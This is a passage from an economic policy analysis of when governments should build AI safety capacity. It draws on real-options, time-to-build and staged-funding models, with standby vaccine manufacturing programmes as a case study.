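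Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked what these results mean for the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and his coauthors modelled whether people who expect further research on a possibly toxic product should consume less of it now than people who do not. In the model, part of what people consume in the first period stays in the environment and adds to the harm in the second. Scientists learn more about the product's toxicity between the two periods.

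Better information has two effects. People will be able to adjust their later consumption to the facts, which makes them better off on average and so less worried about the future. But since they will act on whatever the scientists find, their future exposure also becomes more variable, and some people respond to an uncertain future by holding back now. Economists call this second tendency prudence. For a utility function v, which measures how much people value consumption, risk aversion and prudence are

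A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

Gollier and colleagues show that expected learning leads to more precaution only if prudence (P) is at least twice as strong as risk aversion (A). It strictly reduces consumption only if prudence is more than twice as strong.

For a common family of utility functions, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where γ (gamma) is the degree of relative risk aversion and c is the level of consumption. The condition is then that γ is no more than 1. Expected learning favours precaution when γ is below 1 and consuming more now when γ is above 1. It has no effect when γ equals 1, the value at which an extra 1 per cent of consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

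They then add irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption in the second period. When P is at least 2A, this constraint strengthens the case for precaution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information reduces present consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the two effects oppose each other, and the net result can be more precaution or less. These findings hold only for a particular family of utility functions or a simple kind of risk, such as one with two outcomes. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the argument for keeping options open has a "weak economic basis" because of such competing effects.

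All of these results compare how much effort is best now if people expect to learn more with how much is best if they do not. Even when the expectation of learning lowers the best present effort, that effort can still be large. A government that accepts all of them could therefore have good reason to spend heavily on AI safety now, but the reason would be the expected harm, and the prospect of better evidence would not strengthen it.

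### When to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the harm in each sector that uses it is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more damage when people misuse it. Some of these sectors will then be unable to switch back.

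Society does not know whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives with a chance λ each year. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will not be one, so in this model "no news is good news". Write p for the probability that a disaster is coming. It changes at the rate

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

Acemoglu and Lensman start p at 20 per cent, as in the worked example, and set λ at 5 per cent. p falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and to about 3 per cent after 40.

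A sector should adopt the technology when

this year's gain > p × λ × η × lifetime loss,

where η (eta) is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the lifetime loss is what it would suffer if it were stuck. With η at one half and harm between one and five times a sector's output, adoption should be very slow. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, the formula implies that even the least dangerous sectors should wait about 18 years. Adoption then speeds up as people become more confident, and it is complete after about 40 years. For comparison, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

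If the technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the potential harm grows along with productivity. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. This result depends on the harm being large. If a sector's harm is smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

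The model's weakest assumption is that a year without a disaster is equally good evidence at any stage. This follows from treating the technology's power as affecting how bad a disaster is but not how likely it is. For AI, a year in which weak systems cause no disaster is poor evidence about much stronger ones.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, wider early adoption of AI makes people more likely to discover any harm, so it works as an experiment if they can then stop using AI.

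Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 4. Next period's welfare counts for 0.9 of today's. With these illustrative numbers, Gans's model gives the following shares of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, permanent |
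|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 26% | None | All | 47% |
| 30% | None | All | None |

The middle row shows most clearly why the answer differs from Acemoglu and Lensman's. At 26 per cent, the expected harm slightly exceeds the benefit, so a regulator who could learn nothing more would keep AI out. If adoption is reversible, the regulator should accept a small expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. If adoption is permanent, it should still allow a trial, but in less than half the economy. In the top row, AI looks worth having from the start, but if adoption is permanent, the regulator should adopt it more slowly because it may learn more.

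The case for rapid adoption is therefore strong for harms that people can notice and stop, such as discrimination by a hiring system, but weak for harms whose first clear sign is a catastrophe. Gans seems to accept something like this in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he writes that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments over a pause.

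### From adopting AI to building defences

Both models address when to adopt AI and apply to safety capacity only by extension. Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not support waiting in general, because delaying adoption is the cautious choice in it, whereas a government that delays building safety capacity is taking a risk. The models also include only one of Pindyck's two irreversibilities. Adoption may be permanent, but there is no sunk spending on protection, so neither model can show when that spending should begin. Both assume a planner who can set the pace of adoption, which may be unrealistic when developers are competing.

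Still, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives a rough idea of what protection might be worth. The probability of disaster and the chance of being stuck with the technology appear in it only multiplied together, so halving either has the same effect. With their numbers, it takes about 16 years without a disaster for the probability to fall from 20 to 10 per cent. Safety capacity that halved the chance of being stuck, for example by making it possible to shut systems down, would reduce the expected loss by as much as those 16 years. They make the related point that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

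Gans comes closer to the question when he considers investment in reducing harm, such as better cybersecurity or regulators who can react more quickly, which he treats as a form of insurance. When people learn by using AI and can reverse its adoption, such insurance also makes learning less valuable, because there is less harm left to avoid. He also suggests improving learning in the lab, since it may be the cheapest way to find out about harm. Much of what evaluation teams do is learning of this kind. But his model takes the amount of protection as given, so it leaves out the cost of buying protection early and the possibility that protection ordered after the harm appears will come too late.

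## The case for starting early because building takes time

The worked example has so far assumed that a government can build safety capacity instantly once it learns that the danger is real. In practice, capacity has a lead time, the time from the decision to build it until it works. The warning lead is the time from when people recognise a warning until the danger arrives. If building takes longer than the warning lead, a government that waits for the warning pays for the capacity and still suffers the harm.

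### A threshold for waiting

With the example's illustrative numbers (probability of danger p = 0.2, loss averted L = 100, cost I = 10), building now was worth 10 and waiting was worth 18. Let q be the chance, if the danger is real, that capacity begun at the warning is ready in time. A government that waits still pays 10 when the warning comes, but it averts the loss only with chance q, so waiting is worth

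p(qL − I).

Building now is still worth pL − I, assuming that capacity begun today will be ready. Building now is therefore better when

q < 1 − (1 − p)I/(pL).

With the base numbers, the right-hand side is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so the government should build now unless it has at least a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time after a warning. If that chance, q, is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4, compared with 10 for building now. The Dixit-Pindyck value of waiting, which was 8 when building was instant, then falls to zero.

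Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. The expected loss from delay is the chance that the danger is real and the capacity late, multiplied by the loss, or 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14. The expected regret from building now is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so building now is better by 6.

A warning that is on average as long as the lead time isn't long enough. Suppose that once a warning has come, the danger is equally likely to arrive in any month in which it is still pending, and that it takes m years on average. Capacity with a lead time of T years is then ready in time with chance

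q = e^(−T/m).

If the lead time T equals the average warning lead m, q is only 0.37 and waiting is worth 5.4, so the government should build now. It should wait only if T is less than about half of m.

Capacity begun today may also be late. If it will be ready with chance r, building now is worth prL − I, and the condition becomes

r − q > (1 − p)I/(pL).

With the base numbers, building now is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being ready by more than 40 percentage points. A long lead time is a reason to start early only while there is still time to finish, so the case for building now is weaker if the danger is very close. For example, if capacity begun today has a 30 per cent chance of being ready and capacity begun at the warning has no chance, building now is worth −4, and the government does better to build nothing.

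### How far a very large loss can decide the answer

When building was instant, waiting was better by 8 however large the catastrophe. But if L is 10,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance of finishing too late, waiting is worth 1,978 and building now 1,990. The government would have to be more than 99.6 per cent sure of finishing in time for waiting to be better.

| Probability p | Loss averted L | Value of building now | Build now if q is below |
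|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 1,990 | 0.996 |
| 0.02 | 100 | −8 | Never build now |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 190 | 0.95 |
| 0.0002 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.50 |

The third row shows a limit to the argument from lead time. At p = 0.02 and L = 100, building now costs 10 to avert an expected loss of 2, so it is not worth doing even if the government will have no second chance. If the loss is 1,000 instead, building now has a positive NPV, and the government should do it unless it has at least a 51 per cent chance of being on time if it waits.

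Winter and Bullock's argument for almost unlimited spending is stronger when building takes time, although it fails when the government can safely wait. If a measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping is worth a thousand times its cost, the government should delay only when it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of finishing in time after a later start. Hardly anyone could be that sure about a new institution.

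However, a large L is not enough to justify building now, because the decision depends on the expected loss, pL, and the worst outcomes are usually also the least likely. In the last row of the table, the loss is a thousand times the original and the probability is a thousandth of the original, and the threshold is lower than at the start. At such small probabilities, the decision also depends on differences in p that no evidence about AI comes close to resolving. If p is 0.00002 instead of 0.0002, the expected loss falls from 20 to 2 and the government should not build now.

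L is also only the loss that the capacity would avert, which may be far smaller than the threatened loss. If an evaluation team would prevent only one in a hundred of the catastrophes it was set up to stop, a threatened loss of 10,000 gives an L of 100. A government with a limited budget should also value the 10 it would invest at what that money would achieve elsewhere. If spending it on pandemic defences would avert an expected loss of 30, then I is effectively 30, and with p at 0.2 and L at 100 the government should not build AI safety capacity now.

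A very large L is therefore a good argument against waiting when p is at least a few per cent and the capacity would help. The argument is weak if it relies on the size of L to make up for an estimate of p that is largely guesswork.

### Construction that can pause

Economists added construction time to their investment models in the 1980s, and an early result favoured waiting. In the working paper *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1985, published in a journal in 1987), Majd and Pindyck consider a factory that costs $6 million. The firm can spend at most $1 million a year on it, so construction takes at least six years. The firm earns nothing until the factory is complete, but it can stop at any time and resume later at no extra cost, so each payment buys an option to make the next one.

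In Majd and Pindyck's model, the value of a finished factory rises and falls at random. The firm should spend at full speed when that value is above a cutoff and spend nothing when it is below. Their main case has an interest rate of 2 per cent, a payout rate of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. The firm should then begin only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million today, compared with $8.6 million if it could build instantly. The cutoff falls as the work proceeds, to $7.03 million when $4 million remains to be spent and $1.82 million when $1 million remains.

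Most of the gap between $11.02 million and $8.6 million comes from the six years of income that a firm starting today misses before the factory opens, and has little to do with uncertainty. Without that income, the factory is worth $7.69 million at the cutoff, or 1.36 times the construction payments, which are $5.65 million in today's money. The ratio for the instant factory is 1.43. Construction time therefore makes the project less attractive but does not increase the margin that the firm requires for giving up its option.

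More uncertainty still favours delay. The cutoff for starting rises from $9.03 million at 10 per cent volatility to $24.53 million at 40 per cent. A firm that has not started can watch the factory's value and begin when it is high enough, losing only some income while it waits. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, note that Milne and Whalley reconsidered Majd and Pindyck's large effects in 2000.

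### How uncertainty can hasten investment

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found in 1996 that uncertainty can instead encourage investment. In their model, revenue begins a fixed time after the firm decides to invest, and the firm can abandon the project. Jeon and Nishihara (2024), in *Certainty Equivalent and Uncertainty Premium of Time-to-Build*, explain that being able to abandon the project spares the firm the worst losses, which encourages it to invest more aggressively.

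A hypothetical factory illustrates this. It costs 50, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Its profit is 20 this year and will change permanently next year, with equal chances of rising or falling. In the less uncertain case, it will become 50 or −10 a year, and in the more uncertain case, 80 or −40. The average is 20 in both cases. If profit turns negative, the firm can close the factory at no cost.

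Suppose that building takes a year. In the more uncertain case, a firm that starts today has an even chance of earning 80 a year from next year on. That income would be worth 800 today, so starting is worth 400 minus the building cost of 50, or 350. A firm that waits a year and builds only if profit is high has an even chance of gaining 750 next year, which is worth 341 today. Waiting saves the 50 if profit is low, but if profit is high the firm misses a year of it while building. In the calmer case, the missed year is worth only 50, and waiting is slightly better, at 205 against 200.

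| Assumptions | Advantage of starting now, profit 50 or −10 | Advantage of starting now, profit 80 or −40 |
|---|---|---|
| Building is instant, the firm can close | −7 | −7 |
| Building takes a year, the firm can close | −5 | 9 |
| Building takes a year, the firm cannot close | −55 | −191 |

If building is instant, a firm that waits misses only this year's profit of 20, however good next year turns out to be. If the firm cannot close the factory, a wider range of profit makes the bad state worse as well as the good state better, and the bad news principle applies in full. Uncertainty hastens investment only in the middle row, where building takes time and the firm can escape the bad state. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* shows that the construction period can itself provide an escape, because the investor has the option to abandon the project before it is finished.

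Even with a long lag, more uncertainty can delay investment. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it has an exact solution. When the lag is short, uncertainty discourages investment. When the lag is long enough, the relation is an upside-down U, and a longer lag widens the range in which uncertainty encourages investment. In an earlier version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, the upside-down U describes the profit level that triggers investment. As uncertainty grows, the firm first requires a higher profit before it will invest, then a lower one.

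The invented factory follows the same pattern. If its profit is certain to stay at 20, the firm should start now, because starting now is worth 150 and waiting is worth 136. If profit will be either 40 or 0, the firm should wait, because waiting is worth 159 and starting now is still worth 150. If profit will be either 80 or −40, the firm should once again start now.

Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that a longer lag and greater uncertainty both raise the value a project must reach before a firm invests, as in the older theory, unless the project is reversible enough or grows fast enough. Evidence from real firms is mixed but leans towards the older theory. According to Jeon and Nishihara, most empirical studies find that uncertainty reduces investment. In a 2018 study of American copper mines, however, Marmer and Slade found that uncertainty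 increased investment in projects that take time to build.

### When a shortage takes years to fix

An electric utility is a closer comparison than a factory, because its main concern is having too little capacity when people need it. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, model a utility that chooses when to build and how much, while demand for power fluctuates but grows on average. In the model, power stations last forever, so the utility cannot undo its investment. It pays for each unit of idle capacity and pays more for each unit it lacks, because it must then buy power from its neighbours.

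In a model with a 5 per cent discount rate, a utility whose power stations take one year to build responds to a rise in the yearly fluctuation in demand from 10 to 450 megawatts by starting its next station about a year later and building a larger one. If stations take eight years to build, the same rise leads the utility to start slightly sooner and hardly changes the station's size.

When building takes years, uncertainty gives a utility a reason to build later and a reason to build sooner, and the two roughly cancel. The reason to wait is that more uncertainty makes a surplus more likely, and the utility can't get rid of a surplus. The reason to build sooner is that it can't end a shortage quickly. If it could build instantly, it could end any shortage at once, so only the reason to wait would remain.

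They cancel exactly if the discount rate is zero and the lag is long enough. Write F for the fixed cost of each project, g for the average yearly growth in demand, and s and e for the yearly cost of a unit of shortage and a unit of excess. The best plan does not depend on uncertainty at all once the lag is at least

h* = √(2Fe / [gs(s + e)]).

Economists call this certainty equivalence because the utility should act as if it knew demand would follow its average path. With Bar-Ilan and colleagues' figures for the power industry, h* is about ten months. It falls as shortages become more costly, and rises to about seven years if a shortage costs only a tenth as much as an equal surplus.

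In this model, the cost of a shortage matters much more than uncertainty. With an eight-year lag, doubling that cost makes the utility start building when it has about 300 megawatts more spare capacity, which is about ten months earlier at the assumed growth in demand.

Aid and colleagues warn against making too much of the cases in which uncertainty hastens investment. These occur only for certain parameter values, and the effects are very small. In one set of simulations by Bar-Ilan and coauthors, multiplying uncertainty by five moved the investment threshold by only 1 per cent. A long lag does, however, reliably weaken uncertainty as a reason to wait.

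Aid and colleagues' model gives a simple rule for a planner who supplies electricity. Capacity, including whatever is under construction, should never fall below the best forecast of demand for the date a new station would open, minus one allowance for discounting and another for uncertainty. When construction takes a long time, a mistake about the trend in demand does much more harm than a mistake about its volatility. For AI, this suggests that a government whose evaluation teams take three years to set up should plan for the models it expects in three years. The speed of AI progress would then matter more than the uncertainty in today's estimates of the danger.

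### From factories to safety capacity

These economists were thinking of aircraft, mines and power stations, and only some of their assumptions fit safety capacity. Majd and Pindyck's limit on the speed of construction seems realistic, although a government may be able to build faster by spending more. Their assumption that a firm can pause construction at no cost seems unrealistic. They acknowledge that a real firm would have to maintain a half-built factory and keep its workforce available, and an evaluation team whose funding stopped for two years would probably lose most of its people. Their model also has no deadline, so a firm that starts late loses income but never the whole project.

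Bar-Ilan and Strange assume that an investor can abandon a project, which fits spending on salaries and rented processors fairly well but fits a laboratory hardened against theft less well. The utility model comes closest to the purpose of safety capacity because it includes a direct cost for shortages. But the utility's shortages are small and frequent, and it can buy power from its neighbours, whereas a government that lacks the means to contain an escaped AI system may find that no other country has them either. Certainty equivalence also depends on steady growth in demand, which is a doubtful assumption for a danger that could appear suddenly.

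A more basic objection is that investment in the factory models produces a flow of profit, whereas safety capacity is useful only if a danger arrives. In Majd and Pindyck's model, a firm that loses no income by delaying never invests, so a government that applied the model literally to capacity with no use in quiet years would wait for ever. But a government that delays loses protection, and that loss takes the place of the firm's lost income. The utility model already works this way, because a spare power station is valuable there only for the shortages it prevents.

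In another respect, the comparison with profit understates the case for starting early. The hypothetical factory lost one year of income by opening late, about a tenth of its value in the good state, whereas safety capacity that is ready a month after the catastrophe may not prevent any of the harm.

The objection does succeed against the claim that uncertainty itself is a reason to hurry. Suppose the danger becomes rarer but worse, with p falling from 0.2 to 0.02 and L rising from 100 to 1,000, so that the expected loss stays at 20. If q is 0.3, the advantage of building now falls from 6 to 4.2. In the factory example, a wider range of profit made the good state better while the firm avoided the bad one, so missing a year lost more profit on average. In the safety example, the expected loss from being late is 14 in both cases, and the only change is that the government is more likely to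 waste the 10 it spends on building. Because it cannot waste more than 10, building now stays ahead by at least 4 however rare the danger becomes, as long as the expected loss remains 20.

Uncertainty about the lead time itself, by contrast, is a reason to invest sooner. Jeon and Nishihara show that a firm should start earlier if it does not know exactly how long construction will take, provided that the average time stays the same. Because of discounting, finishing a year early adds more value than finishing a year late takes away. Construction times can be hard to predict. The Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3, for example, was due in 2009 but was not complete until 2022.

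For a government with a deadline, discounting matters less than finishing on time. Suppose the danger always arrives three years after the warning. If capacity takes exactly two years to build, the chance of finishing in time, q, is 1, and waiting is worth 18 in the base example. If it takes either six months or three and a half years, with equal chances, the average is still two years but q is only 0.5. Waiting is then worth 8, which is less than the 10 from building now. But if construction takes four years on average, a government that starts at the warning can finish in time only if construction goes faster than average, so variability helps it. Uncertainty about lead time therefore strengthens the case for starting early mainly when a government that waits for the warning would expect to finish with time to spare.

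The right to abandon carries over more directly. Suppose a government that builds now pays 5 at the start and learns whether the danger is real before paying the other 5. It makes the second payment only if the danger is real, so the expected cost falls from 10 to 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. Building now is then worth 14, and the threshold for q rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A government that might have waited because it had a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time should now start at once. If the government learns nothing until it has spent the whole 10, the threshold stays at 0.6.

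## The case for a small standing capacity that can be expanded

The government in the last example paid half the cost, learned whether the danger was real, and then decided about the other half. A standing core, or warm standby, extends this approach. The government builds a small part of its safety capacity now, keeps it working, and pays for the rest only if a warning comes. Supporters agree with the advocates of waiting that most of the money should stay unspent until the danger is clearer. But they would start at once on some preparations, which they think would take too long if begun after a warning.

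### Paying in stages

The formal argument for splitting the cost comes from the economics of research. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) studied projects that a funder pays for in stages and can drop at any point. The benefit arrives only at the end, but each stage reveals something about how large it will be. As with Majd and Pindyck's factory, each payment buys an option to make the next one, which economists call a compound option.

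Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, give a version with only two stages. As an illustration, suppose the first stage costs 1, the second costs 9, and the finished project will be worth 8 on average. A funder who must commit to the whole project expects to lose 2. But suppose the first stage shows whether the finished project will be worth 14 or 2, which are equally likely. The funder can then pay for the second stage only after a good result, and expects to gain −1 + 0.5 × (14 − 9) = 1.5. Half the time the funder spends 1 and gets nothing back. Weitzman and colleagues argue that this money is not wasted, because the project would not have been worth starting without the chance to stop early.

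Roberts and Weitzman solve the problem for a project with a great many small stages. Let C be the expected cost still to pay, μ (mu) the present estimate of the final benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate, counting only the uncertainty that the work itself will remove. They assume that the benefit follows a bell curve and that σ shrinks in step with C. The funder should then continue as long as

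C < σ × φ(μ/σ) / [1 − Φ(μ/σ)],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. If C is 10 and σ is 5, the project is worth starting once its expected benefit reaches 7.9. If σ is 10, an expected benefit of 3.0 is enough. When σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the funder should start even if the expected benefit is slightly below zero, because a project that turns out badly will never reach completion.

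Uncertainty was a reason to wait in McDonald and Siegel's model because the investor could learn about the project for free by watching. Roberts and Weitzman's funder learns only by paying for the next stage, so here uncertainty is a reason to begin.

Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal, which the US government was considering in 1980. They estimated that the fuel would cost $44 a barrel when oil cost $30, so a large industry looked like a bad investment. But $10 billion in subsidies would pay for three to five full-sized plants and remove much of the uncertainty about the cost. They calculated that building these plants was worth starting if the expected gap between the two prices was $11 or less. The gap would shrink that far in ten years if oil prices rose by more than 1.5 per cent a year after inflation, or 3.2 per cent if more of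 the fuel's cost rose with them. They would have dropped the programme after a disaster, or even if the estimates failed to improve for some time. Oil prices fell steeply in the mid-1980s, and a government following their advice would have stopped before building most of the industry.

A standing core for AI could be useful both for what its staff discover and for letting the government expand faster. The worked example counts only the faster expansion, because in that example the warning comes whether or not the government has built any capacity.

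### The core in the worked example

Take again the case in which a government that waits has a 0.3 chance of being ready in time, with the same illustrative numbers (p = 0.2, L = 100, I = 10). Suppose that a core costing 2 raises this chance, q, to 0.8, and that the remaining 8 falls due only on a warning. The core is then worth

−2 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 100 − 8) = 12.4.

| Choice | Paid now | Paid on warning | Chance of being ready | Value |
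|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the warning | 0 | 10 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Build a core, then expand | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 12.4 |
| Build everything now | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The result depends on the assumption that a fifth of the money buys most of the readiness. Building the core is better than building everything now only if it raises q above 0.68, but it is better than waiting if it raises q above 0.38.

The same arithmetic shows what belongs in the core. A government that waits for the warning has only a 0.2 probability of spending the money, so buying now raises its expected cost by 0.8 of the price. Each percentage point added to q is worth 0.2, so an item that costs 1 belongs in the core if it adds more than 4 percentage points. The core in the example adds 25 points for each unit spent, but the remaining 8 units add only 2.5 points each, so the government should not spend them until the warning.

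If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, an item that costs 1 needs to add only 0.4 of a percentage point. The government should then build everything now unless the core alone brings q to about 0.97. Anyone who thinks the expected loss is very large should therefore regard a small core as inadequate. The middle view suits people who think the stakes are moderate, or who doubt that a full-sized capacity built today would fit the danger that emerges.

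A core also costs money to maintain while it is idle. Suppose upkeep is 0.5 a year, a quarter of what the core cost to build, and the government hears neither a warning nor good news. The core starts with an advantage of 8.4 over waiting, so it can stand idle for almost 17 years before upkeep uses up that advantage. A full-sized capacity with upkeep in the same proportion would cost 2.5 a year to maintain and lose its advantage over waiting in less than two and a half years. Some kinds of capacity, such as a law already on the books, cost nothing to maintain. If the full capacity were entirely of that kind, it would overtake the core after about five years.

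A government can review the core each year, so it doesn't have to decide for all 17 years at once. When a warning comes, it can expect a net benefit of 72 with a core and 20 without one, a difference of 52. Another year of upkeep, which costs 0.5, is therefore worth paying for if the chance of a warning in that year is more than 0.5/52, or about 1 per cent.

These figures assume that the core still works when the warning comes. Suppose instead that q falls by five percentage points each idle year, as people leave and procedures go out of date. This adds an expected loss of 1 a year, twice the cost of upkeep, and in less than six years the core becomes a worse choice than waiting. The best evidence on whether an idle core decays like this comes from vaccine factories.

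### Standby vaccine plants

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, American manufacturers could not supply enough vaccine before the virus had spread. In 2012 the US Department of Health and Human Services therefore contracted with two companies and a university to set up three standby sites that could each make 50 million doses within four months of an influenza pandemic. In normal times, the sites were supposed to stay busy by helping other manufacturers develop drugs and vaccines. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, describes what happened next.

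Setting up the sites cost about $600 million. The government paid about $400 million of that, and one site had also received an earlier federal award. Officials told GAO that keeping one site ready takes $30 million to $60 million a year, or 15 to 30 per cent of the average cost of setting one up. The upkeep assumed in the worked example is in that range. But before COVID-19, the department ordered only about $4 million of work a year from all three sites together. An internal review in 2018 found that two of them were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 per cent.

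Other manufacturers were supposed to fill the gap but stayed away. They worried that the government would push them out in an emergency, and the sites had no record of making approved products. The department had no money set aside for upkeep, and its officials avoided certifying sites as ready because certification would have obliged the department to pay fees it could not afford.

One company left the programme in 2018. When COVID-19 came, the department paid more than $750 million to reserve capacity at the two remaining sites, almost twice what it had spent to set up all three. Staff had to create quality systems that staff at a busy factory would already have tested. None of the sites met the goal for emergency production, and the department ended the programme in 2022.

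The worst failure was at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) presents the findings of an investigation by the Democratic leadership of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which published it, and of another House committee. Federal reviewers found a "failure of quality systems" at the plant in April 2020, a month before Emergent won its pandemic contract. By that summer, Emergent was reporting that most of its temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience. The plant's senior director of quality changed twice in eight months. In March 2021, tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the plant was making at the same time as Johnson & Johnson's, had contaminated a batch of the latter.

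By May 2022, failures at Emergent's plant had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses, including some that expired in quarantine. That August, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported another 135 million lost doses, for a total of 525 million. GAO puts federal payments to Emergent for reserved capacity at $506 million, while House investigators, citing the department, put them at $330 million.

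The programme failed the test that the government set in 2012, although regulators eventually released about 180 million doses from the plant and the Texas A&M centre helped to make two vaccine candidates. Emergent BioSolutions, in *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement*, called the programme "a logical and innovative idea" and presented leaving it as the company's own proposal. Texas A&M CIADM, the university's site, describes its selection as "an important success for the nation and for Texas".

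More work alone might not have prepared the sites. Emergent had received almost all the orders that the department placed before the pandemic, including work on Ebola and Zika vaccines, but these were for small batches for clinical trials. Officials told GAO that the experience did not necessarily carry over to production for a whole population. Tewari makes the corresponding point about companies that adopt AI, arguing that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless what people learn on a small scale is still useful on a large one. A core therefore needs regular work that resembles the emergency, and even then bad management can ruin it. Emergent's executives knew about the quality problems for years.

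The European Union later tried a different design. In 2022 its health agency, HaDEA, invited manufacturers to bid for contracts under EU FAB, which had a yearly budget of €160 million. HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023) announced agreements with four contractors, including Pfizer, to reserve capacity for 325 million vaccine doses a year. At the budgeted price, that is about 50 cents per dose of annual capacity. The manufacturers must keep their plants up to date, train staff, monitor their suppliers and hold stocks where necessary. If the European Commission recognises an emergency and buys vaccine, they switch to production. In 2026 the EU's health emergency authority, HERA, was planning a pilot to reserve capacity for protective equipment too.

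This design deals with the main weakness of the American sites, because the EU pays for readiness every year and at least some of its contractors make vaccines commercially. Their workers stay in practice by making ordinary products, and the companies have a business reason to keep good workers. Nobody will know whether the arrangement works until the Commission activates it in a real emergency. American officials have also proposed relying on established manufacturers, but representatives of one of the old sites warned GAO that a network without regular orders would be an "on-paper" exercise.

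A government could copy Europe's vaccine approach for AI by paying private evaluation firms, or even AI companies, to keep staff available for emergencies. These staff would have the right skills and plenty of current work. But some would be employed by the companies whose models were causing the emergency, a conflict of interest with no close parallel in vaccines.

### Who will stop it, and who will expand it

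The value of 12.4 depends on the government paying the remaining 8 if a warning comes and keeping the money otherwise. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that organisations do this. They argue that flexibility comes from being able to abandon an investment, not from splitting one large payment into smaller ones. If the government would never refuse to pay the remaining 8, the first payment in effect commits it to the full amount.

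The holder of a share option can see the share price, cannot change what the share is worth, and faces an expiry date. A manager running a research project usually has no market price to consult, can affect the project's value, and has no fixed date for deciding whether to stop. A failed test shows that the team did not succeed with the time and money it had, but it cannot prove that the team would fail with more. Work on one idea also turns up others, so there is always a new reason to continue. Adner and Levinthal add that senior executives may hold a portfolio of options, but the careers of people running a single project depend on that one option. At one technology company, managers used the name "death row" for projects that the company had agreed to end but kept extending.

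Research on AI danger seems especially open to this criticism. A team that finds nothing dangerous in this year's models can always argue that next year's may be different, and it may be right. In the worked example, a government that expands the core whatever the evidence shows pays the full 10 for capacity that is ready only 80 per cent of the time. This is worth 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 6, less than building everything at the start.

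A core can also fail in the opposite way, if a real warning comes and nobody expands it. If the government pays the remaining 8 after a real warning with probability a, the core is worth 14.4a − 2. Building everything now is better if a is below about 83 per cent, because it does not depend on a later decision. The core is still better than waiting unless a is below about 19 per cent, because a government that waits also has to act on the warning.

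Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set milestones, deadlines and criteria for stopping before the project begins. They acknowledge that a team that must stop on a set date will throw away some discoveries made along the way. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), a reply to critics, they distinguish open-ended discovery from investments that give access to follow-on steps people can list beforehand. Their criticism applies mainly to open-ended discovery. On this view, staging suits evaluation and emergency response fairly well, because a government can say today that expansion would involve more testers, a second secure site and bringing a dormant legal power into force. It is much less suited to research groups looking for new ways to make AI safe.

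AI companies already use rules of this kind, called if-then commitments. If a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the company commits to having specified safeguards in place before it goes further, and to pausing if it does not. Anthropic published an early example in 2023. A government could attach a similar rule to its budget. For example, if evaluators find that a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the finance ministry would release the second-stage money within 30 days. If evaluators have made none of the listed findings after five years, the core's budget would shrink unless the legislature votes to keep it.

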